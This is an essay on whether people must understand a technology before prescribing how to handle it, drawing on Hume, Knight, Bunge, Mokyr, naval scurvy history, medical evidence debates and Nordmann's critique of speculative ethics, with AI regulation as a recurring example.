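# Must we understand a technology before we can say how to handle it?

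## What does it mean for guidance to rest on understanding?

Guidance on a technology is any statement of what people should do about it, including laws, bans, safety standards, research priorities and a doctor's advice to hold off on a new drug. Governments, companies and researchers often give such guidance while they still know little about the technology. Critics object that people should learn what a technology is and does before they tell others how to handle it. Defenders reply that it may cause harm before people have learned this. Regulators of chemicals and medicines have had this argument for decades. People now have it about artificial intelligence (AI), especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work, though the term has no agreed definition. Much of the argument depends on what "understanding" means and which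 parts of it a given piece of advice relies on.

### Descriptive and prescriptive statements

A descriptive statement is about how things are, were or will be, such as "asbestos dust causes lung disease". A prescriptive statement is about what someone should do, such as "employers should extract the dust". Grammar does not always distinguish the two. "This system is unsafe" has the form of a description, but people usually say it to recommend something.

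Decision theorists often divide the prescriptive side again. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988) use "normative" for theories of how an ideally rational person would choose, and "prescriptive" for help to real people, who make mistakes and cannot make up their minds. In one of their examples, patients, graduate students and physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Treatment A killed 10 patients in 100 at once but left 38 alive after five years; treatment B killed nobody at once and left 26 alive after five years. When the figures were given as deaths, 61 percent of subjects preferred B, but when they were given as survivals, 37 percent did. The descriptive finding is that the wording affected the choice. Under the usual normative theory it should not, because both presentations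 contain the same information. The prescriptive problem is what an adviser should do for a patient whose choice changes with the wording. The adviser could show both sets of figures together, and subjects who saw both chose much as those who saw only deaths did.

Bell and colleagues adopt this vocabulary only for their own chapter, and they acknowledge that other authors use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably. The looser usage is enough for arguments about technology, where "prescriptive" can cover any statement of what people should do. Their test for prescriptive models is still worth keeping. They ask whether a model helps people make better decisions, which is a question of fact.

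### One prescription taken apart

Take the prescription "developers must register AI systems above a certain size", where size might mean the amount of computation that went into training the system. (Registration as actual law comes up much later.) Someone who argues for it probably relies on something like this:

- A serious accident with an AI system would be bad enough to justify putting developers to some trouble to prevent it.
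- Larger systems are more capable of serious harm than smaller ones.
- Most developers of large systems will register them if the law requires it, and will not hide them or move abroad.
- Officials who have the register will notice dangers that they would otherwise have missed.
- The officials will then act, and their action will prevent some accidents.

The statement about how bad an accident would be is a value premise, a claim that an effect is good or bad. The statements about developers and officials are causal premises, claims that an action will have a certain effect. The statement that larger systems are more dangerous is a descriptive claim about the technology itself, and without it there would be little reason to set the threshold by size.

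People can reject the rule at any of these points, and where they disagree affects which evidence could change their minds. Data on how firms responded to similar rules might persuade an opponent who expects developers to move abroad, but it will not persuade one who agrees that the rule would prevent accidents and still thinks preventing them doesn't justify state supervision of research.

The premises are easier to separate in writing than in thought. Bell and colleagues warn that a person's concerns about outcomes can influence his estimates of probability, and vice versa, and that a preference for one course of action can influence both. Someone who dislikes regulation may well come to believe that it does not work, and may sincerely present his disagreement with its supporters as one about evidence.

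### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The idea that no prescription follows from facts alone is usually traced to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that moral writers move without comment from statements joined by "is" to statements joined by "ought", a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading was that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare and other philosophers call this "Hume's Law".

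Scholars still argue over whether Hume meant anything so strong. On one reading, he denied only that strict demonstration can reveal good and evil, which leaves open whether a probable argument could. On another, people need feelings of approval and disapproval to acquire the ideas of virtue and vice, but once they have those ideas, they may draw some moral conclusions from facts about causes and effects. Defenders of this reading point out that Hume often draws such conclusions himself.

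The registration rule does not depend on how that dispute ends. Without the value premise, a person who did not care about accidents could accept every factual statement and still see no reason for the rule. Hume makes much the same point about action in general when he says that knowing one thing causes another does not concern us if we are indifferent to both. Causal knowledge directs an impulse to act, but the impulse has to come from something else. So no number of facts is enough to support a prescription without a value premise.

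Facts can still undermine a prescription. Hume allowed that people may loosely call a desire unreasonable when the thing that prompts it does not exist, or when the chosen means will not achieve the end. Prescriptions can fail in the same two ways. If large AI systems pose no special danger, or if registering them prevents no harm, the case for requiring registration fails even though nobody's values have changed.

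### Four things one may understand

"Understanding a technology" can mean at least four things:

- knowing what it is: what it consists of, and what belongs to the category;
- knowing how it works: the mechanism that produces its behaviour;
- knowing what it will do: its effects if nobody intervenes;
- knowing what an intervention would change.

The American economist Frank Knight came close to the last two in an account of deliberate action in general. He wrote in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that to act, we must infer what the future would have been without our interference and what change our action will make in it. A prescription depends on that change. We cannot tell what to do from a forecast of disaster alone, since a proposed measure might leave the disaster as likely as before or make it worse.

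Knight also listed four sources of error. We perceive the present incompletely, predict the future badly, misjudge the consequences of our actions, and do not act exactly as we planned. A registration law could go wrong in all four ways. Officials may not know which large systems already exist. They may be wrong about what those systems will do or how developers will respond to the law, and the agency that enforces it may not do what legislators intended.

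How the thing works is missing from Knight's list, and guidance can often do without it. Suppose a factory inspector finds that workers fall ill less often where employers extract the dust. She has grounds to order extraction even if she has no idea how the dust injures a lung. She can also extend the order to a factory she has never visited. Knight thought that all practical reasoning works like this: the world is too varied to know in detail, so people assume that things alike in some respects will behave alike in others. (The philosopher Mario Bunge's account of technological rules deals with how far to trust a rule of this kind.)

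The two sorts of knowledge overlap even less in the registration example. Most of the factual premises are about developers and officials. An engineer who could explain every computation inside an AI model would know no more than anyone else about whether its developer will move abroad. Understanding the mechanism matters more for the premise about size and danger, because a theory of why larger systems acquire dangerous abilities would support or undermine the threshold. A good record of what systems of different sizes had done might serve instead.

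But when a technology is new and nobody has tried the proposed measure on anything similar, there is no record to rely on, and a theory of how the technology works may be the only reason to expect one result over another. Understanding the mechanism is then a way to find out what an intervention would change, and the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in practice.

### Three claims in one slogan

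Someone who says "you cannot regulate what you do not understand" may be making any of three claims. The belief claim is that guidance needs some belief about effects. The evidence claim is that guidance needs good evidence of effects. The mechanism claim is that guidance needs both that evidence and a theory of the mechanism behind the effects.

The claim that guidance rests on belief is close to a truism. Anyone who recommends a measure as a means to an end believes that it might serve that end. The nearest exception is a rule that people support for its own sake. For example, they might support a ban on machines that deceive their users because they think deception is wrong whatever its consequences. Even that rule relies on the descriptive belief that the machines do deceive. How much someone must believe is a separate question. *The Idea of Precaution*, a work on the regulation of new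 biotechnologies, examines the thesis that there can be a duty to prevent damage even when people know only that its probability is above zero. Taken alone, this thesis would support a duty to prevent almost any harm, including harms that a precaution might itself cause, because almost any harm has a probability above zero.

Bell and colleagues give advice that meets the belief claim but has trouble meeting the evidence claim. For some decisions they favour a procedure in which a person assigns a probability to each way the world might turn out and gives each consequence a utility, a number for how good it is. The person then picks the option with the highest sum of utilities multiplied by their probabilities. Bell and colleagues admit that they cannot point to a trial in which half of 100 randomly chosen people learned the procedure and did better in life than the other half. They mention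 some favourable laboratory data but add that sceptics do not find it very convincing. They favour the procedure anyway, partly because it is transparent in simple cases and partly because it appeals to many people who have thought hard about such problems. A strict version of the evidence claim implies that they should have kept quiet, which seems too severe for advice that a reader can try and drop. The same shortage of evidence looks more serious for a law that binds a whole industry, so the evidence claim is probably more plausible for some guidance than for other guidance.

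According to the mechanism claim, even a successful trial is not enough to support an adviser's guidance, because she must also explain why the procedure works. A respectable reason for this requirement is that an effect researchers have measured in one setting may disappear in another, and without a theory it is hard to predict where.

People often take an argument for one of these claims as support for another. The observation that nobody can sensibly advise on something they know nothing about supports only the belief claim, but a critic might conclude from it that advice must wait for a theory. An opponent might answer with a rule that worked before anyone could explain it. This counts against the mechanism claim, but not against the evidence claim if people had already seen the rule work when they adopted it.

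### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Knowledge of effects also comes in degrees, and three of these have names with fairly settled technical meanings. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no agreed probabilities. Under ignorance, there are possible outcomes that no one has thought of.

Knight established the distinction between risk and uncertainty, and his standard case of risk was insurance. An insurer can estimate from past records how many houses will burn down next year, though not which ones. Uncertainty arises when a situation is so unusual that nobody can put together a group of similar cases to count. Asbestos was an example in the 1930s, when people suspected it was dangerous but could not say how dangerous. Slides on precaution from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013)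 class it as an uncertain hazard in the 1930s and a known risk in the 1990s.

Knight conceded that in an isolated decision the distinction makes no difference to conduct. The person deciding turns his hunch into something like odds and treats them as he would any others. A government that decides once whether to license a new technology is more or less in that position. It can put a number on its judgement, but the number is not based on a count of past cases, and people who do not share the judgement have little reason to accept it. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), which draws on historical case studies of hazards, treats conventional risk assessment as too narrow for such situations. It recommends scenarios and safety margins as aids, but admits that they do not adequately assess the options either. *AI under great uncertainty* counts public policy on AI among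 these situations, and notes that decision makers often lack precise values as well as probabilities, so the value premise may be as unsettled as the causal ones.

The agency's main example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals. They were inert under ordinary conditions and less hazardous, by conventional measures, than the substances they replaced. Until 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism by which CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, nobody had thought of an ozone hole, let alone estimated its probability. This is good evidence for people who care about mechanism, since scientists first recognized the harm through a theory of how the chemicals behaved.

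Total ignorance may be rare. *States of Uncertainty, Risk–Benefit Assessment and Early Clinical Research* questions whether it is realistic in modern clinical research, where some comparable experience usually exists. The European Environment Agency distinguishes cases in which nobody knows from cases in which somebody knows but the decision-makers do not. Better communication can fix the second problem, but the first calls for research and for technologies that people can change or abandon.

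Some guidance is possible even against harms that nobody has imagined. The agency argues that there were warning signs about CFCs from the start: they were new, they lasted a long time in the environment, and they would spread everywhere, so any problem they caused would take many years to go away. Regulators could have known these properties without knowing what the chemicals would do. A size threshold for AI systems would work in a similar way, because officials can measure size before anyone knows what a system can do. Such a screen also catches harmless things. The agency drew its lesson largely from substances that turned out badly, so its cases cannot show how many safe and useful ones the same test would have held back.

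## Can a rule work when nobody knows why it works?

The mechanism claim is the most demanding version of the slogan. Anyone who holds it must reject a measure that has worked every time people tried it, if nobody can explain why. The philosopher David Miller points out in *Putting Science to Work* (2007) that farmers, beekeepers and metalworkers got results long before theoretical science could explain them, and that few successful cooks know any chemistry even now. So the mechanism claim is false if it means that a rule cannot work without a theory. Its defenders can still argue that nobody should trust an unexplained rule very far. Whether they are right depends on what a theory adds to a rule.

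### From a law to a rule

The philosopher of science Mario Bunge, in *Technology as Applied Science* (1966), took up this question, and one of his examples was the loss of magnetism in heated metal. He went from science to practice in three steps:

1. A law: magnetism disappears above a certain temperature, the Curie temperature, which is about 770 °C for iron.
2. A statement about an action: if someone heats a magnetised piece of iron past 770 °C, it will lose its magnetism.
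3. A rule: to demagnetise a piece of iron, heat it past 770 °C.

The law would be true even if nobody had ever owned a furnace. The statement about heating involves a person's action, but it is still a description that is either true or false. The rule adds a goal. The German philosopher of technology Klaus Kornwachs puts this scheme into logical notation in *A Formal Theory of Technology?*. His rule is roughly "if you want B, and A produces B, then try to get B by doing A", and he classes it as normative because it contains a goal. In the earlier registration example, the value premise comes in at this point.

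The scheme also has a companion rule, which is to avoid B by refraining from A. Anyone who wants to keep the magnet magnetised, for example, should not heat it past 770 °C. This is sensible advice, but it can fail even though the law is true, because hard knocks or a strong opposing field can also demagnetise a magnet.

For Bunge, a rule is never true or false. It is effective or ineffective, and its effectiveness does not line up neatly with the truth of the law:

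| What happens | "If heated, then demagnetised" | "To demagnetise, heat" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone heats the magnet and it loses its magnetism | True | Effective |
| Someone heats the magnet and it stays magnetised | False | Ineffective |
| Nobody heats the magnet and it loses its magnetism anyway | True | Unknown |
| Nobody heats the magnet and it stays magnetised | True | Unknown |

Logicians count an "if … then" statement as true whenever its condition is not met, so the middle column reads "true" for a magnet that nobody heats. But in those cases nobody has tried the rule. Bunge concluded that we cannot deduce the effectiveness of a rule from the truth of a law. Kornwachs reports that this conclusion still irritates engineers, and he acknowledges a dispute over whether the mismatch between law and rule is more than a familiar oddity of "if … then" in formal logic.

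A rule can fail in practice even when the law behind it is true. Laws describe simplified bodies under selected conditions, and a real workshop contains a lot that they leave out. Iron loses its magnetism above 770 °C, but a worker who heats a magnet to demagnetize it may still have a magnet afterwards. The furnace may heat the iron unevenly and leave its core below 770 °C, or the iron may pick up a little magnetism again from the earth's field as it cools. The law does give her a reason to try heat, and an explanation if heat works. Bunge calls a rule with this kind of backing "grounded".

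A rule's success does not show that the theory behind it is true, because people can act successfully on a mistaken theory. Kornwachs adds that people can often pass on a technique and use it well with "know how without know why".

Miller raises a difficulty about where rules come from. Laws let people infer effects from causes, but someone with a practical problem knows the effect she wants and needs a cause she can bring about. According to Miller, she has to guess it. Lord Kelvin and Lord Rayleigh both made important contributions to hydrodynamics, but neither believed that a heavier-than-air flying machine was possible. Ernest Rutherford, who proposed the nuclear theory of the atom, in 1933 dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

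These scientists failed to foresee an invention, but the adviser usually has a proposal in front of her already and must judge whether it will work. A theory is more useful for that, because she can use it to rule proposals out. Miller himself thinks that science influences technology almost entirely in this negative way, and he regards this as an important service.

### Techniques with a narrow base

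The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives theory a larger role. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he set out to explain why the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain between about 1750 and 1830, and why it later spread. A review from the Independent Institute describes his division of useful knowledge into two categories. Propositional knowledge is general knowledge of nature, such as the properties of atmospheric pressure. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of technique, such as how to build a steam engine. (This is a narrower use of "prescriptive" than the one in this report, since instructions for building an engine do not include the claim that anybody should build one.)

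Mokyr calls the propositional knowledge behind a technique its "epistemic base". At its narrowest, the base is only the knowledge that the technique works. It can also include beliefs that later turn out to be false. Mokyr claims that people can use a technique with a narrow base well, but have trouble extending, repairing or improving it because they don't know which parts they can safely change. They also waste effort. Virginia Postrel's *When knowledge was spread around so was prosperity* quotes him as saying that inventors who do not know why things work "do not know what will not work", so some keep looking for perpetual motion. Fertiliser illustrates the benefit of a wider base. Farmers had manured their fields for thousands of years, but chemists developed synthetic fertilisers only after the discovery of nitrogen's role.

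The steam engine is a harder case for Mokyr. Miller cites the historian George Basalla's judgement that Thomas Newcomen, who built a practical engine, had neither the education nor the inclination to study the vacuum. The French scientist Denis Papin had studied it, but he never got beyond a small laboratory demonstration. Mokyr could reply that someone can use a technique without knowing why it works, as long as they can talk to someone who does. Postrel reports that Mokyr thought such contact between theorists and practitioners was an important part of the Industrial Revolution. This is hard to test on a whole economy, where many other things were changing at once. The effects of a narrow base of knowledge are easier to see in a single technique, such as the British navy's well-documented use of citrus juice.

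### Lemons, limes and scurvy

Scurvy killed sailors who spent months without fresh food. Their gums bled, old wounds reopened and they grew too weak to work. The cause is a lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to make connective tissue. Eighteenth-century physicians generally blamed putrefaction of the body's fluids, which many attributed to bad food or long exposure to cold and damp.

In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with scurvy and divided them into pairs. He gave them all the same basic diet and added something different for each pair: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, seawater, a spiced paste, or two oranges and a lemon a day. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, after six days the two men who ate the fruit had improved markedly, the two who drank cider had improved slightly, and the other eight had not improved. Two patients per treatment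 is a very small sample, but Lind had compared treatments side by side, which most people with a theory about scurvy had not done.

Lind published the results in a treatise in 1753, and the navy took 42 years to act on them. According to the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of medical trials, the navy's Sick and Hurt Board was not unreasonable for the first thirty years, though some people later called the delay one of the most foolish episodes in the history of medicine. Lind's treatise was one of a great many suggestions about scurvy that the board received, and lemon juice was not a new idea. Lind had also recommended heating the juice to make a concentrate that would keep. Because he did not know why the juice worked, he did not realize that heat would destroy much of the vitamin, so it is not surprising that people who tried the concentrate saw no benefit.

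The evidence that persuaded the Admiralty was also practical. In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* sailed to India, giving each man two-thirds of an ounce of lemon juice a day in his grog, and had no serious outbreak of scurvy. The Admiralty approved lemon juice for the fleet in 1795. The Naval Historical Society of Australia credits the naval physician Thomas Trotter and says that the Admiralty had ignored a 1781 memorandum from his colleague Gilbert Blane, while the magazine Ocean Navigator credits Blane with the 1795 order. Lemon juice was scarce at first, and in home waters surgeons could use it only as a cure. Once the navy could issue it regularly, scurvy became rare in the fleet, well over a century before anyone identified the substance in the juice that prevented it.

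The navy later switched from lemons to limes. Ocean Navigator dates the change to shortly after 1795, but this is probably too early, because the main switch to West Indian limes came around 1860. Limes were cheaper and grew in British colonies. They were also sour, and many people believed that acid cured scurvy. The BBC's *James Lind* traces this belief to Lind himself, while BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* maintains that Lind had shown the opposite. Whatever Lind believed, the results of his trial suggest that acid was not the cure, since the men who took sulphuric acid or vinegar did not get better.

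The lemon ration contained about 10 milligrams of vitamin C, according to the operator of the sailing ship Bark Europa. That is roughly the daily minimum, so a weaker fruit was likely to fall short. Secular Solstice's *Cycles Of Scurvy* says fresh lime juice is a quarter as powerful as fresh lemon juice. If both figures are right, the same measure of fresh lime juice would have supplied about 2.5 milligrams. *Cycles Of Scurvy* is the text of a speech, which is a weak source for numbers, but BlueSci also reports that limes contain much less vitamin C. The navy's juice was probably weaker than fresh juice, because suppliers let it stand in open tanks and pumped it through copper tubing. People also used both "lemon" and "lime" as general words for citrus, which made the difference harder to notice.

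For some years hardly anyone noticed that the protection had gone. Ships had become faster and sailors ate better on land, so few went without fresh food long enough to fall ill. Polar explorers did, and scurvy broke out on George Nares's Arctic expedition of 1875–76. A committee appointed by the Admiralty reported in 1877 and put much of the blame on the lack of lime juice in the sledging parties' rations. An old diet manual on Chest of Books likewise blames the outbreak on people who put "their own uninformed belief before knowledge". Some doctors later lost faith in the juice and decided that scurvy came from tainted tinned meat. When men on Robert Falcon Scott's *Discovery* expedition of 1901–04 developed the disease, they recovered on fresh seal meat. Those doctors could take this as support for their view, though fresh meat contains some vitamin C.

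Laboratory experiments provided the answer. In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich produced scurvy in guinea pigs by restricting their diet, which gave scientists a way to test foods. In 1918 researchers tested samples of the navy's lime juice on animals and found that it often gave no protection. The Hungarian biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated ascorbic acid in 1928 without knowing that it was the vitamin that prevents scurvy. Researchers showed that it was in 1932, the year the Naval Historical Society of Australia gives for its first isolation.

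These dates complicate the usual moral of the story. By 1918 researchers had a good test, and they could use it to show that lime juice was useless although nobody yet knew what the missing substance was. The Admiralty could have got the same answer around 1860 by repeating Lind's trial with limes in one group and lemons in the other. It arguably lacked evidence rather than a theory, because it had good evidence for lemon juice and wrongly applied it to lime juice.

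But officials could not have known that limes needed their own trial unless they suspected that the difference between the fruits mattered. A navy doesn't test every shipload on sick sailors. It has to treat some differences as unimportant, and it needs some idea of how the remedy works to decide which ones. The Admiralty had such an idea, but it was wrong. On this point the case supports Mokyr, though a false belief in the epistemic base may do more harm than an admitted gap.

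### The dispute in medicine

Doctors still disagree about how far they can rely on evidence of effect alone. Supporters of evidence-based medicine usually rank randomised trials near the top of a hierarchy of evidence and reasoning about mechanisms near the bottom. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a thesis that conflicts with this ranking. According to a 2014 version quoted by the University of Kent, to establish that A causes B in medicine, one normally has to establish both that the two are suitably correlated after allowing for B's other known causes and that a mechanism links them and can account for the difference A makes to B. The thesis is about how people identify causes and leaves open what causation is.

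The argument for the thesis starts from the weaknesses of each kind of evidence. A correlation may come from bias or an unmeasured common cause, and a plausible mechanism makes this less likely. A mechanism that looks convincing on paper may have no noticeable effect in a patient, or another process may cancel it out, and a trial can reveal this. Russo and Williamson's *EnviroGenomarkers* (2012) describes how people have used the thesis to argue that the hierarchies are flawed because they favour one kind of evidence when both are necessary.

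Critics often cite smoking. Epidemiologists established that it causes lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers and, according to the critics, did so before anyone had established how smoke produces a tumour. Defenders can reply that there was already some evidence of a mechanism, since researchers had produced tumours in mice with tobacco tar. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how detailed the evidence of a mechanism has to be, and on how the thesis is worded. The 2014 version includes the word "normally", so it allows a few exceptions. *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* (2022) gives a stricter version, in which one can establish a causal claim "only if" one has established both the difference and the mechanism. A single clear exception would refute that version.

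Reasoning from mechanisms can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which were a warning sign of sudden death, so it seemed reasonable to expect fewer deaths. When researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients on the drugs died at a higher rate, and in 1989 the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Russo and Williamson can accept this example because they want both kinds of evidence, but it does count against relying on a good theory instead of a trial.

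Some philosophers require only that a causal claim be supported by at least one of the two kinds of evidence. In *Evidence, illness, and causation*, Fiorentino and Dammann (2015) instead ask whether evidence-based medicine would improve if it took mechanisms into account. That question is probably more useful to an adviser, who wants to know whether extra evidence would improve her advice.

Even if the thesis is right, it supports the mechanism claim less than it might seem to. It requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not a theory of how the mechanism works. It is also about when people have established a cause, and they often have good reason to act sooner. On a strict reading of the thesis, the Admiralty had not established in 1795 that lemon juice prevented scurvy. It was still right to issue the juice, because the juice was harmless and scurvy was killing its sailors.

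The extension of the thesis to the social sciences also has critics, but it matters for laws. If the thesis holds there, it applies to the premise that developers will obey a registration law, and the relevant mechanism is how firms respond to legal duties, not how the AI systems work.

### What an explanation adds

An explanation makes it easier to judge when a rule holds. Suppose a metalworker has learned from experience that iron loses its magnetism when it glows bright red, at around 800 °C. The same heat won't demagnetize cobalt, because cobalt's Curie temperature is above 1,100 °C. She could find this out by trial and error, one metal at a time, but if she knows Bunge's law, she knows in advance that each metal has its own threshold and that she should look it up.

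Rules that rely on a proxy for what matters are especially likely to fail in new conditions. The Admiralty used sourness to judge how well a fruit would work against scurvy, and it was a poor guide once the navy changed fruit. The size threshold for registering AI systems would fail in the same way if developers learned to build small systems that were as dangerous as large ones. A theory of why size matters might give officials some warning.

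Knowing why a rule works also helps people work out what went wrong when it fails. After the Nares expedition there were at least three possibilities: the men had not taken enough juice, the juice was too weak, or juice had never been the remedy. Each called for a different response. The committee's diagnosis meant continuing with the same weak juice, while the doctors who gave up on juice ended up further from the truth than Lind had been in 1747. If investigators had known that the remedy was a fragile substance in fresh food, they would have had a reason to test the juice.

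Understanding why a rule works probably helps most when people face a new case. The Naval Historical Society of Australia notes that poor communities in Ireland, who depended on potatoes, suffered from scurvy when the crop failed in 1846–47. People who know only that lemon juice prevents scurvy at sea can't infer that potatoes also prevent it, or that raw meat can do so in the Arctic. Vitamin C explains both, and chemists who know its structure can make it without fruit.

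People can often run a new trial instead of working out why a rule works, if trials are quick and failures do little harm. In work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, some researchers want a theory first, partly because a failed trial could be a disaster.

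## Why do some hold that understanding must come first?

When a technology is still in the laboratory, there may be nothing to test. Brey (2012) points out that during fundamental research, people may not yet know what devices will result, so anything they say about the consequences may be wholly speculative. Some philosophers conclude that people should learn more before prescribing anything. They worry that speculation makes a guess look like a duty, and that nobody can write a sensible rule for something they cannot yet classify. A related worry about law is that early rules put a technology in the wrong categories and then become hard to change, as technologies themselves can.

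### How an "if" becomes a duty

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised the ethics of nanotechnology, which is the engineering of matter at roughly the scale of atoms. Ethicists were then debating whether it would make people immortal or let machines read their thoughts. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, believed that a historical and philosophical understanding of nanotechnology had to come before any responsible discussion of its ethics. He found one pattern of argument in many of these debates, and his clearest example is about immortality. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

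1. If medicine could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder.
2. Nobody has shown that medicine cannot stop ageing.
3. So anyone who now doubts that research will stop ageing is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepts the opening statement but objects that the "if" disappears before the conclusion, which he calls "foreshortening the conditional". The argument needs a further premise, supported by evidence, that research is likely to stop ageing within some relevant period. It also needs the premise that the doubters are delaying the cure, which Nordmann does not discuss.

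Nordmann does not name anyone who draws the conclusion about murder. The closest he comes is quoting the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who said only that he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. Other items on Nordmann's list are closer to what people argued. For example, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology held that if factories could assemble goods from molecules within 20 to 50 years, societies had to prepare for global abundance and reorganise their economies.

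Extending a trend often leads people to forget that a future technology is hypothetical. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words through brain signals. Patients could send 2 bits of information per minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling by concentration to communicating thoughts, because scientists did not know how to locate a thought in the brain, or even whether thoughts are located there.

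The forecast for 2020 was wrong, but by less than Nordmann's objection might suggest. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute through a brain implant, about 40 percent of the speed of ordinary conversation. The implant picked up her attempts to move her mouth, so the researchers didn't have to locate a thought. Nordmann may have been right about the obstacle, but the engineers found a way round it. Engineers also found ways round the obstacles that had led physicists to dismiss flying machines and atomic power.

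Nordmann also used AI as an example. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of inferring from uncertainty that the two outcomes were equally likely. This seems uncharitable, since Bostrom had only asked readers to consider a possibility. The example is also less convincing now. Nordmann called the prospect of human-level AI "incredible", but several large companies now say they are trying to build it.

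He accepted acting on some forecasts. He approved of how people had dealt with global warming, because they first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any breakthrough in science, and then looked for ways to slow it. He added that nobody was calling for ethical reflection on life in a world under water. Today some people would call for it. In 2023 Australia and Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, signed a treaty that lets Tuvaluans move to Australia and affirms that Tuvalu will remain a state despite rising seas. The two countries are planning for the "then", which looks reasonable because there is so much evidence for the "if".

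### Is ethical attention scarce?

Nordmann also argues that worrying about improbable futures wastes ethical concern, which he regards as a scarce resource, because it takes time away from what is already happening. His example is deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to relieve tremors or severe depression. The treatment already affects patients' moods as well as their movements, and he thought it deserved the attention that ethicists were giving to imaginary mind-reading machines.

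Some editors of a book on nanoethics had defended speculation by arguing that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a relevant one. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that this overlooks what the same people could have studied instead. They mentioned remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how doctors and patients deal with each other but had attracted little interest from nanoethicists. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, think the fear of "grey goo" probably took attention from more useful questions, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic. Grey goo is the idea, sketched by the engineer Eric Drexler in 1986, that tiny self-replicating machines might consume the world. Drexler later accepted that manufacturing at this scale does not require machines that copy themselves, but the fear persisted.

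They also argue that speculation can damage a technology's reputation by making people fear it or expect too much of it. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* argues that unrealistic scenarios in the ethics of brain research have drawn attention away from problems in the care of patients.

It is hard to tell how scarce ethical attention is. Nordmann and Rip themselves reported that by 2009 nanoethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Presumably some of the people who wrote them would not otherwise have worked on deep brain stimulation, or on ethics at all. The supply of attention depends partly on money. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, spent 5 percent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its American leader, Francis Collins, imagined a 23-year-old in 2010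 taking a battery of genetic tests and receiving matching preventive drugs. King and colleagues note that medicine had not reached that point by 2010, but they think the early work on ethics did good because it helped people draw up suitable guidelines and legislation. The advice was useful despite the poor forecast, probably because questions about who may see a person's genetic data did not depend on the date.

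### Roache and Grunwald on assessing speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues reconstruct her argument, some speculative possibilities may be great harms or great goods. Telling which are which takes ethical analysis, so people should give future possibilities ethical consideration in order to avoid the harms and pursue the goods. If ethicists wait until a problem has arrived, they can only help clean up, and scientists will have chosen their direction without them.

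King and colleagues reply that the argument leaves open which possibilities deserve the effort. There are infinitely many, so nobody can examine them all. Roache would not exclude even the very unlikely ones. She imagines a child trapped in a cave who will probably be dead before rescuers arrive. Most people would be horrified if the authorities refused to search because the odds were poor. King and colleagues change the example so that several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers to search every cave at once. Then it seems reasonable to start where a rescue is most likely to succeed.

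King and colleagues' version is the better analogy for a research budget, but it does not refute Roache's argument. If one cave held a single child and another held fifty, rescuers might sensibly try the second even with worse odds. Roache accepts that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth anyone's time. King and colleagues take what they call a middle ground, in which speculation is legitimate but has to compete with current problems. Both sides therefore accept that likelihood and value matter, but King and colleagues give initial priority to current and imminent problems, while Roache starts by asking what is most valuable and fears that a preference for the present will be short-sighted.

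Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about the future, provided that people clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't call the result applied ethics. He calls the work "explorative philosophy", an inquiry into what visions of future technologies mean and the assumptions about human beings they contain.

Nordmann and Rip's discussion of brain implants shows what this clarification might involve. A scenario in which implants routinely read people's thoughts assumes better sensors, on which engineers were making quick progress. It also assumes comparable progress in linguistics, psychology and the philosophy of mind, which usually move more slowly. Finally, it assumes that functions stay in one place in the brain, although the brain adapts to implants and other regions may take over. An adviser who separates these assumptions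 can see that evidence for the first does not support the others.

This is close to what Nordmann and Rip asked for when they called for "reality checks" on promises. *From Nano to Quantum* takes up that demand in connection with quantum technology. Nordmann also welcomed far-fetched scenarios as thought experiments, provided that nobody mistook them for forecasts, so Grunwald disagrees with him less than the titles of their papers might suggest. They still disagree about whether exploring a scenario can give anyone a reason to act. Grunwald's refusal to call such exploration applied ethics suggests that it cannot do so by itself.

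Nordmann thought people could tell reasonable extrapolations from idle ones without judging their plausibility, by asking whether they underpin research that somebody is currently funding. Extrapolations about AGI now pass that test easily. He would probably still direct attention to the companies' present claims and choices rather than the distant consequences they predict.

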